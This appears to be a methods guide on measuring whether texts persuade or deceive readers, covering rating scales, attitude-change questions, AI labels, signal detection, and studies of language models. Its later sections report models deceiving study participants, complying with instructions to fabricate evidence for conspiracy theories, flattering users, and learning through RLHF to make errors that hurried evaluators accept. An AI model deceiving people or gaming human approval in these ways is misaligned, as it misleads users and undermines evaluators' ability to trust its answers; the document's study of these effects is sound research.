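To calculate the correlation across the 12 readers, let *x* be a reader's rating and *y* her outcome. Both have an overall average of 65. The correlation is

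Σ(*x* − 65)(*y* − 65)/√(Σ(*x* − 65)² × Σ(*y* − 65)²) = 1,468/1,532 = 0.96

The ratings predict almost perfectly which readers will have high outcomes, yet they rank the messages in exactly the wrong order.

The 1,468 is the sum of 1,500 from differences between readers of the same message and −32 from differences between the messages' averages. The correlation of 0.96 comes almost entirely from the differences between readers, but the choice of a message depends only on the differences between averages.

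If every reader of A had an outcome 4 points higher and every reader of C an outcome 4 points lower, ratings and outcomes would match exactly. The message-level correlation would rise from −1 to 1, while the reader-level correlation would rise only from 0.96 to 1.00. Unless the reader-level correlation is perfect, the message-level correlation could be positive or negative. In O'Keefe's review, the message-level correlation averaged −0.05 across 35 studies.

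### Why readers' ratings and attitudes go together

O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect readers more than messages. A smoker who has already set a date to quit is likely to find an anti-smoking advertisement persuasive, and a committed smoker is likely to dismiss it. The smoker with a quit date is also more likely to have quit six months later. Ratings would therefore correlate positively with quitting even if the advertisement had no effect on anyone.

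Several studies fit this explanation. Daily smokers rated warning labels as less effective than occasional smokers did, and people who had received the HPV vaccine gave higher ratings to messages recommending it. The same problem could mislead someone testing the drinks-tax message. Suppose supporters of the tax rate it 5.5 out of 7 on average and opponents rate it 3.5. The average would be 4.5 in a sample with equal numbers of each, and 4.9 in a sample with 70% supporters. If each sample rated a different message, one message could appear more convincing without being any better. Random assignment removes this bias from the comparison, but the ratings still don't measure persuasion.

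### The case for ratings

O'Keefe's review drew several replies. Cappella argued that ratings are a "reliable, valid, and efficient measure of persuasiveness". Few people would dispute that they are efficient, and multi-item scales are usually reliable, so the disagreement is about validity. Davis and Duke cited the success of public health campaigns to support using ratings in planning. But the success of the advertisements a campaign chose doesn't show that the ones it rejected would have done worse.

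Noar, Barker and Yzer emphasised how much the studies differed in their rating questions and designs. This is a stronger objection, because an average across good and bad questions could hide the success of the good ones. Noar and other colleagues also reviewed six studies that followed people who had seen tobacco education messages. Ratings correlated at 0.26 with later intentions to quit and at 0.20 with attempts to quit or similar behaviour. Because these studies measured ratings before the outcomes, the results can't be explained by people rating a message more highly after they had quit. They are still correlations across readers, so they have the problem that O'Keefe identified.

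*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), by Dillard, Shen and Vail, reports five sets of data in which finding a message convincing seemed to cause persuasion, not the reverse. Even if that is right, the highest-rated message may not be the best choice, because one with a lower average rating might persuade more people in some other way.

Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, provide better evidence for ratings. They randomly assigned 1,514 US adolescents to watch either advertisements against vaping or unrelated control videos over three weeks. The advertisements received higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit and made the adolescents less susceptible to vaping by the last. The researchers distinguished "message perceptions", which are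 about the advertisement itself, from "effects perceptions", which are about its likely influence on the viewer. In a statistical analysis of how the advertisements worked, effects perceptions accounted for much more of the benefit than message perceptions did.

In this trial, ratings correctly picked out the more persuasive videos, but the choice was easy because the trial compared anti-vaping advertisements with unrelated videos. A campaign needs help choosing between two anti-vaping advertisements, which this comparison doesn't provide. Adolescents who already disliked vaping may also have been more inclined to say the advertisements would influence them.

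A calculation shows how much help ratings could give. If ratings and effects both follow bell curves across texts, with a message-level correlation of *r*, the higher-rated of two random texts is the more persuasive with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where the angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.25 gives 58%, the figure in O'Keefe's review. If the 0.41 applied to messages, ratings would pick correctly 63% of the time, and even a correlation of 0.8 would give only 80%. The dispute is thus about whether a weak guide is slightly better than chance, and neither answer would make ratings a good substitute for an experiment when two texts are close.

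Noise in small studies could also have made ratings look less accurate than they are. The planned drinks-tax study, for example, has 40 messages with ten readers each. Given the earlier standard deviations of 25 points between readers and 3.42 between messages, a true message-level correlation of 0.8 would appear as only about 0.3. With 200 readers per message it would appear as 0.7, but that requires 8,000 people. An evaluator relying on ratings should check them against measured effects for her own kind of text, which takes one large experiment.

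### Examples from studies of AI

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned technical explanations of another AI system's predictions into short narratives. Readers found the narratives more convincing in 93% of cases for one type of explanation and 90% for another, but they became no more likely to agree with the system. These results are compatible because a clearer explanation can give people better grounds to reject a prediction.

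In an experiment, Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but more persuasive wording didn't increase this further. The most extreme wording may even have put some readers off. With only 80 people for each type of explanation, the study could have missed a small benefit.

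The people who rate a text may also not be the people it is meant to persuade. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic posts on Reddit. Crowdworkers gave higher ratings to some replies that took account of the conversation and the poster's history, although many other kinds of tailoring did not help or made the replies worse. The word "persuasive" in the title refers to these ratings. The replies are meant to change the behaviour of the people who wrote the toxic posts, who may react differently from crowdworkers.

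The same paper cites a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which AI replies tailored to hateful posts could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. This shows that tailoring a reply to its context can have the opposite of the intended effect. The two studies used different systems, so the highly rated replies wouldn't necessarily do the same.

### Asking readers whether they changed their minds

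Readers may not answer accurately when asked, "Did this message make you more or less supportive of the tax?" Pollsters often use this wording. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found nearly 200 such questions in US polls from 2017 and 2018. In one Alabama poll, 29% of voters claimed that allegations of sexual misconduct against Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him.

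Graham and Coppock suspected that these voters meant they supported Moore anyway. People often use a question about change to express their present opinion, which psychologists call response substitution. To test this, the researchers let a random group of participants state their level of support before asking whether it had changed. The share who reported any change fell by 10 percentage points, which suggests that some people had only wanted to express their opinion.

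One of their experiments concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans reported no change. The researchers also randomly assigned people to read a description of Cornish with or without the accusation. The results were the reverse of what the direct answers had suggested: the accusation changed Democrats' support by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale but lowered Republicans' support by 2 points. Democrats had presumably been unwilling to vote for him in the first place.

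Graham and Coppock recommend asking two questions instead. After reading the drinks-tax message, a reader rates her support, then estimates what she would have answered without reading it. If she gives 56 and 53, her self-reported effect is 3 points. In a randomised version, people in the control group give their opinion, read the message, and estimate what they would have answered if they had read it first. The researchers average these differences over both groups.

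They tested both methods on ten pieces of information, analysing Democrats and Republicans separately. Compared with the randomised experiment, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 cases, and the two-question method in three. A later *Errata* makes four corrections but leaves these counts unchanged. According to one correction, the two-question method showed a statistically significant loss of support among Democrats in the Cornish case, where the experiment had detected no effect.

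This is strong evidence against asking the direct question, though the difference between 12 and 3 probably exaggerates the advantage of the two-question method. Some of the true effects were close to zero, so even a fair estimate could easily have had the wrong sign. The two-question method also used some of the same answers as the experiment, so chance errors would tend to push both results in the same direction. Even so, its estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in six of the 20 cases.

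People may also be unable to answer accurately. Graham and Coppock cite research showing that people remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. If a message moves a reader from 40 to 56, she may sincerely believe that she was always at about 55.

SurveyMonkey's *how to ask about attitude change* reports a similar test the company ran about a new COVID variant. When asked directly, 39% of people said they were more concerned, compared with 17% when asked to imagine not knowing about the variant. The company considers the lower figure more accurate. It may well be, but only an experiment with a control group could confirm it.

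This problem also affects ordinary rating scales. Readers may agree that "This message will cause changes in my behavior" because they already favour the behaviour, not because they expect to change. That weakens the case for using effects perceptions to compare texts. Asking people to imagine their earlier opinion makes more sense when everyone has already heard the news and researchers can't form a control group. An evaluator with a new text can withhold it from half her participants, so she doesn't need them to guess its effect.

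### Labels that identify AI text

Labels are a useful way to test ratings because they let researchers change what readers believe about the author without changing the text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC web page, to 3,861 British adults from a probability-based panel. Half of them saw a line and an icon at the end identifying ChatGPT as the author.

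The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy but had no significant effect on their support for it. But the study had no control group that read nothing, so it can't show how much the article persuaded anyone. If the article had little effect on support, the label had little effect to reduce.

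*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured people's opinions before and after they read a message. The researchers had GPT-4o write messages of about 100 words on four policies, such as paying college athletes, and corrected the factual errors. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, with a label naming an expert AI model or a human policy expert as its author, or with no label.

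| Label | Average change in support | Rated accuracy (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.4 pp | 63.5 |
| Human policy expert | 10.7 pp | 64.8 |
| No label | 9.4 pp | 63.9 |

After adjusting for policy and initial support, Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI label changed persuasion by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 points compared with the human label (interval −2.9 to 0.8). The comparison with no label is more relevant to laws that require labels on AI text, since human text would normally remain unlabelled. Of those who saw the AI label, 95% passed a check on whether they believed it, as did 89% of those who saw the human label.

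In this study the label had no significant effect on rated accuracy either, so the results don't show ratings diverging from persuasion. The word "expert" could be one reason for the difference from the British result, since it may have made the AI sound more trustworthy than a plain reference to ChatGPT would. The messages also cited statistics and named authorities, and readers may judge such evidence without thinking much about who assembled it. Among older participants, however, the message was about 3 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

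A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two groups are the same, because a small study can miss a real effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter and check whether the data rule it out. Conversations with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a label based on the EU's AI Act. The test ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. According to the paper's subtitle, however, telling people that the chatbot intends to persuade them does reduce persuasion.

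Ibrahim and colleagues tested stronger labels on sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Warnings that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and of its moral trustworthiness by 0.16 to 0.18. But the warnings didn't significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

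Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection", but their data allow a less pessimistic reading. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, and the intervals extend to reductions of about 0.2, as large as the fall in trust. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be meaningful, and only one of the four results (two warnings, two outcomes) rules out a benefit of that size. The warnings clearly damaged the chatbot's reputation, but it is uncertain whether they also slightly weakened its influence.

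The experiments don't support the conclusion a regulator might draw from lower ratings, that a label protects people from persuasive AI, or the one a company might draw, that a label would ruin a helpful health message. To find out how a label affects persuasion, an evaluator has to measure opinions with and without it, as Gallegos and colleagues did.

### Where ratings are useful

Ratings are a good way to find drafts that readers can't understand or don't want to finish. Finding a serious problem of this kind doesn't take many readers. If a sentence would confuse one reader in five, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that it will confuse at least one of ten readers. By comparison, detecting a one-point difference in persuasion between two messages took about 9,800 readers per message.

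For the drinks-tax study, the evaluator could show each draft to ten people who won't take part in the main experiment. She would ask them which side the message takes, whether any sentence confused or annoyed them, and whether they would have stopped reading. She might remove a draft if at least three of the ten get its position wrong. This rule belongs in the preregistration, like any other rule for dropping drafts. She shouldn't assume that the ten highest-rated drafts are the most persuasive and keep only those.

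The main experiment can also include ratings if they come after the questions about the tax. Rating the message first may make readers examine it more critically or feel pressure to give an opinion consistent with their rating. The ratings and comments can help explain the result. If a message has no effect and most readers call it confusing, the evaluator has a plausible reason to revise it and can test the new version in another experiment.

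Sometimes the evaluator wants to know the reader's reaction itself. A charity may refuse to send a message that donors find manipulative, even if it raises more money. In the sycophancy experiment, the warnings made people less inclined to use the chatbot again, which could matter to its developer whether or not the warnings changed how much the advice influenced people.

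## Measuring whether a text deceives

An evaluator can't detect deception from readers' ratings, because readers who have accepted a false claim don't know it is false. The evaluator has to ask readers about specific claims already known to be true or false.

### Claims with known answers

Suppose the drinks-tax message contains the claim that a similar tax halved childhood obesity in the next town, but health records show that it did not. The evaluator asks both groups whether the claim is true. If 57% of the message group and 40% of the control group say yes, the deceptive effect is 17 percentage points.

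The questions should also cover what the text implies. A message could truthfully say that obesity fell in the next town after the tax, but leave out that it fell just as much in towns without one. Readers who correctly answer "Did obesity fall?" may still be wrong about "Did the tax cause the fall?"

The evaluator needs to ask readers about true claims as well as false ones. If she asks only about false claims, she can't tell whether a text misled readers about obesity or made them more willing to believe any claim about the tax. A reader who rejects every claim would also get a perfect score.

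### Why spotting AI text is a separate matter

Many studies test whether people can tell AI writing from human writing. This doesn't measure whether the writing deceives them about its subject, because both models and people can write accurate or false reports. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) measured the two separately in *Can Humans Tell?*. Participants rated short news texts on one scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and on another from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". The texts included real and fake news written by humans and by six language models.

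The average source rating was about the same for human and machine texts, and Loth and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably tell them apart. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgments were split the same way, only about 46 were of human writing, and the study could have missed a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. Someone who called every text machine-written would also have been right about 98% of the time.

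Participants' accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". This suggests keeping such surveys short, though the evidence is weak. The paper reports that everyone judged at least five texts, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people average about two each, so it is unclear how many people judged 30 texts.

People who recognise an AI can still be misled by it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed quiz questions with a language model, and 94% of them correctly identified it as an AI. In their last conversation, the model always gave a different answer from theirs, and its answer was wrong about half the time. Even so, 69% of those who had identified it as an AI switched to its answer.

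Labeling AI content can also make people misjudge what is true. In Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 1,354 people judged news posts with pictures, some with an AI label. The labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI-generated images, but they also made people more hesitant about true claims with such images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. The study tested images, but it cites similar work on text by Altay and Gilardi, who found that AI labels lowered trust even in true headlines.

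### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell true claims from false ones from how ready they are to call any claim true. Let *H* be the share of true claims that readers call true, and *F* the share of false claims that they call true. Let z(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination is

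*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

and response bias is

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]/2

The theory assumes that each claim seems more or less plausible to the reader, and that she calls it true if its plausibility exceeds some threshold. The plausibility of false claims follows one bell curve and that of true claims another, and *d′* is the distance between their centres. If *d′* is 0, she can't tell true claims from false ones. The bias *c* is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative *c* means she accepts claims easily, and a positive *c* means she is sceptical.

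Suppose the control group calls 80% of true claims and 40% of false claims true. Then

*d′* = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 and *c* = −(0.84 − 0.25)/2 = −0.29

In the message group the figures are 90% and 57%, which gives

*d′* = 1.28 − 0.18 = 1.10 and *c* = −(1.28 + 0.18)/2 = −0.73

The message group believes 17 more falsehoods in every hundred, although it discriminates as well as the control group. The message has made readers more credulous about true and false claims alike. Other texts could produce quite different patterns:

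| Group | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Message that makes readers more credulous | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.1 | −0.73 |
| Message that makes only the false claims more believable | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.7 | −0.51 |
| General warning about misinformation | 0.70 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 0.03 |

The two messages have the same deceptive effect on false claims, but only the second makes readers worse at telling true claims from false ones. The warning makes readers more sceptical of everything, so they reject ten more true claims in every hundred. Someone who asked only about false claims would think the warning had succeeded.

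A simpler measure of discrimination is *H* minus *F*. By that measure, readers of the first message did get worse, from 40 points to 33. The two measures disagree because *d′* depends on the bell-curve assumption, which may not hold for a particular set of claims. Evaluators should therefore publish both *H* and *F*, so that others can calculate either measure. The rise in *F* is still the deceptive effect, whatever happens to *d′*.

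Pooling answers from readers with different biases can distort *d′*. Loth and colleagues found that their participants fell into two groups, "Skeptics" who distrusted nearly everything and "Believers" who trusted most of it. If every reader has a *d′* of 2, but half have a bias of −1 and half a bias of 1, their pooled shares are *H* = 0.74 and *F* = 0.26, which give a *d′* of only 1.28. Calculating *d′* for each reader and then averaging is safer. But a reader who calls every true claim true has an *H* of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of claims she called true and 1 to the number she judged.

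For the drinks-tax message, the evaluator could ask about five true and five false claims in random order. Only some of the claims should appear in the message, to show whether any credulity extends to claims the message didn't make. With 200 people per group, the margin of error on the difference in *d′* would be about ±0.18 if all the answers were independent. It would be somewhat wider in practice because one person's answers tend to be correlated.

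### Explanations for false verdicts

An early experiment with a language model shows why a test of deception should include true claims. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

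Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding explanations raised it by another 0.32. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and explanations again made the effect larger. An evaluator who asked only about false headlines would have missed this second effect.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because the ratings had more room to move in one direction than the other. If someone rates a false headline 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, an honest explanation can lower her rating by at most 0.5, but a deceptive one can raise it by up to 3.5. A fair comparison would be between people whose initial ratings are equally far from the answer that the system supports.

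### A quiz with paid persuaders

A quiz with right and wrong answers lets researchers measure how much the same persuader helps or harms people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants ten questions with two possible answers each and paid them for correct answers. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded.

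People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer, and to 62.4% when a person did. People chose the wrong answer 45% of the time after Claude's argument, but 30% of the time when they worked alone, so the deceptive effect is 15 points.

Signal detection gives more information. Let *H* be the share of people who choose the right answer when the persuader argues for it, and let *F* be the share who choose the wrong answer when the persuader argues for it. For people working alone, *F* is their error rate.

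| Condition | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.702 | 0.298 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Human persuader | 0.780 | 0.376 | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.824 | 0.449 | 1.06 | −0.40 |

By this calculation, talking to a persuader hardly changed people's discrimination, meaning how well they told right answers from wrong ones. It made them more willing to accept whatever answer the persuader supported, and Claude had a larger effect than human persuaders did. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages. Liu and colleagues separately report that people followed Claude's correct advice 89% of the time, and with that figure discrimination would have improved slightly. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, discrimination fell from about 1.4 to 1.2. In both experiments, the change in people's willingness to accept the persuader's answer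 was clearer than the change in discrimination.

When Claude argued for wrong answers, people followed it about 1.6 percentage points less often with each question in the quiz. Its influence did not decline significantly when it argued for right answers, and human persuaders kept the same influence throughout. The decline suggests that people can learn to distrust a model, but each participant heard both good and bad advice, so the quiz didn't test what happens when a model is always wrong.

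### Advisers who are always wrong

Jones and colleagues asked each participant 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and how confident they were in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

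In the first experiment participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in the second they did not. Both used a fifth question on which the participant had little confidence. The third experiment assigned this feedback at random. It used the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model had to talk people out of something they knew.

| Experiment | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
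|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, unsure participants | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, unsure participants | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, confident participants | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, confident participants | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had misled them, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not visibly reduce the adviser's influence. The difference between the 48% in the last row and 38% is not significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

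These percentages are not deceptive effects, since some unsure people would change their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that someone with confidence *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1, switches by chance with probability

(1 − *k*)/2

The formula gives an average of 40% for the unsure participants in the first experiment and 3% for the confident ones in the third. With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong was therefore about 20 points above chance in both groups, though the result in the third experiment was not quite significant. The formula assumes that stated confidence predicts how often people switch. A control group that answered twice without an adviser would have measured the switching rate.

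Readers' reports are poor evidence of whether a model was trying to deceive them. Without feedback, participants rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed it just as often. With feedback, the ratings were 5.6 and 3.0, but when asked why the adviser had been wrong so often, participants found honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

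How easily a model misleads people also depends on what they already know. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave a model an advantage of about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident in their first answer, but 17 points when they were 90% confident. Few readers know the obesity rate in the next town, so a false claim about it should be easy to believe. Testing only claims like that would lead the evaluator to overestimate how well the message could deceive readers about familiar subjects. She can record readers' confidence beforehand and report results separately for confident and unsure readers.

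Models may be more persuasive when defending right answers partly because they sometimes stop defending wrong ones. They abandoned their assigned position in 8% of conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which they had to defend a right one. An evaluator should therefore record whether the model actually argued for the falsehood. Otherwise, she might credit readers with resisting an argument that the model never made.

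### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-checker with web access classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the arguments in favour usually promoted a falsehood.

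The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it debunked it. In the second experiment, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size in either experiment.

The study had no control group that skipped the persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues left it out because people in similar earlier experiments barely changed their beliefs after an unrelated chat. Random assignment still supports the total difference between the two groups, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment. It is less certain how much of that difference came from promotion and how much from debunking. Without a control group, the claim that a model misleads as effectively as it corrects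 is therefore also less certain. If belief had risen by 2 points without any argument, for example, the effect of promotion would be 11.6 points and that of debunking 14.1.

In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion, a difference the averages don't show. Promotion produced more small changes, while debunking persuaded a minority to largely give up the theory.

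### Trust in a model that misleads

Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments of the model version that promoted the theory as stronger than those of the version that debunked it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also said the promoting version gave them more new information and was less adversarial, but they rated both as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking.

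The difference in trust is small, and in the second experiment it was not quite significant. The question was also about "AI technologies like ChatGPT" in general, not the model people had just used. One sentence in the paper contradicts the abstract and discussion by reporting that ratings favoured the debunking model across all four experiments combined. The preference for the promoting model is therefore clearest in the first two experiments. Even there, it may reflect agreement more than deception, because participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, and the debunking model had to argue against those theories. Either way, an evaluator could not have identified the misleading model by asking people which model they trusted.

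### Why counting false statements is not enough

In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Debunking remained about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations, the model failed to promote the theory and often argued against it instead, which lowered belief. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before. Selectively chosen true statements could still mislead people, as in Tarsney's example of the politician and the tax rise.

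The fourth experiment compared newer models from four companies, with permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory. Among the three models that complied, the one with the smallest share of false claims had the largest estimated effect, so counting false statements would have been a poor way to rank them by effect. These models also differed in other ways, and three are too few to establish a pattern.

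True but misleading statements are hard to count. When two researchers independently labelled conversations from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, their agreement on misleading statements was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the other features ranged from 0.48 to 0.86. Asking readers what they believe after reading avoids this problem, because the evaluator doesn't have to decide which sentence misled them.

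The effects on belief were reversible, at least immediately. In the first experiment, a second, debriefing conversation that corrected the false claims brought average belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. The fourth experiment also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about the theory. The share who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking. It rose by at most 8.8 points after promotion by the three compliant models, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say they would share than about what they privately believe.

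### Whether training on human feedback hides errors

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told the models which side to take. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary training could make a model's errors harder to spot without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their judgements. Training then pushes the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve answers that merely look right, the model may learn to produce those.

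The researchers tested models on reading comprehension and programming. For the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a passage, a question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. They judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

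The main measure was the false positive rate (*F* in the signal detection formulas), the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that an easier set of errors could not explain a change in the rate.

| Task and source of reward | *F* before | *F* after | Change in approval | Change in evaluators' error rate |
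|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 | +15.6 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 | +14.4 |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. But a rise in *F* alone doesn't show that errors became harder to spot, because evaluators might simply have become more willing to approve everything, like the credulous readers of the drinks-tax message. The last two columns help to settle this. If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, then

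approval rate = *aH* + (1 − *a*)*F*

error rate = *a*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *a*)*F*

Subtracting the error rate from the approval rate gives *a*(2*H* − 1). If accuracy stays the same, *H* can rise only if approval rises more than the error rate. In programming, approval and the error rate rose almost equally, so *H* hardly changed. In reading, where about half the answers were correct, *H* fell by about 10 points with the first reward model and rose by about 2 points with the second. These are approximations, but in all three cases evaluators accepted many more wrong answers without a comparable gain on right ones, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

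The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but evaluators had only three minutes. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and even before training they were wrong more than 40% of the time. The results describe hurried checking, which is common, but they may not hold for someone who reads the whole passage.

### The 2026 critique

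In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training was less ordinary than the original paper suggests. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it couldn't score answers on whether they were correct. The model could therefore earn a higher score almost only by sounding convincing.

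Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passages.

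Wen and colleagues responded that the reward model's limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also lack the time to check long documents. This is true of some human evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question should lack the passage too. The paper had also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either restriction, so the critique is convincing on this point.

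The critique does not overturn the measurements of human judgement. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. They also reran only one of the three setups. In programming, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. These faults are less severe, and nobody has shown how much of the programming result they explain. The critique also does not dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

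The remaining finding is narrower than the original title suggests. A model that learns from a judge unable to check the facts can produce errors that hurried people are more likely to accept. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers, and these models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, which supports this reading. It is not yet known whether well-run training on human feedback also makes people more likely to accept a model's errors.

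To find out, researchers would have to show the corrected model's answers to human evaluators and report both *F*, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, and the number of wrong answers. Suppose training reduced the share of wrong answers from 51% to 28%, as in the rerun, but raised *F* from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. People would be misled less often, even though they caught a smaller share of the errors.

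## Using expert reviewers

Evaluators usually need an expert to establish whether a text's claims are true. A survey can show that readers wrongly believe a drinks tax halved obesity, for example, only if someone has already established that it didn't. Evaluators may also ask experts to label manipulative passages or predict which draft will persuade the public. An expert who is good at one of these tasks may be poor at another.

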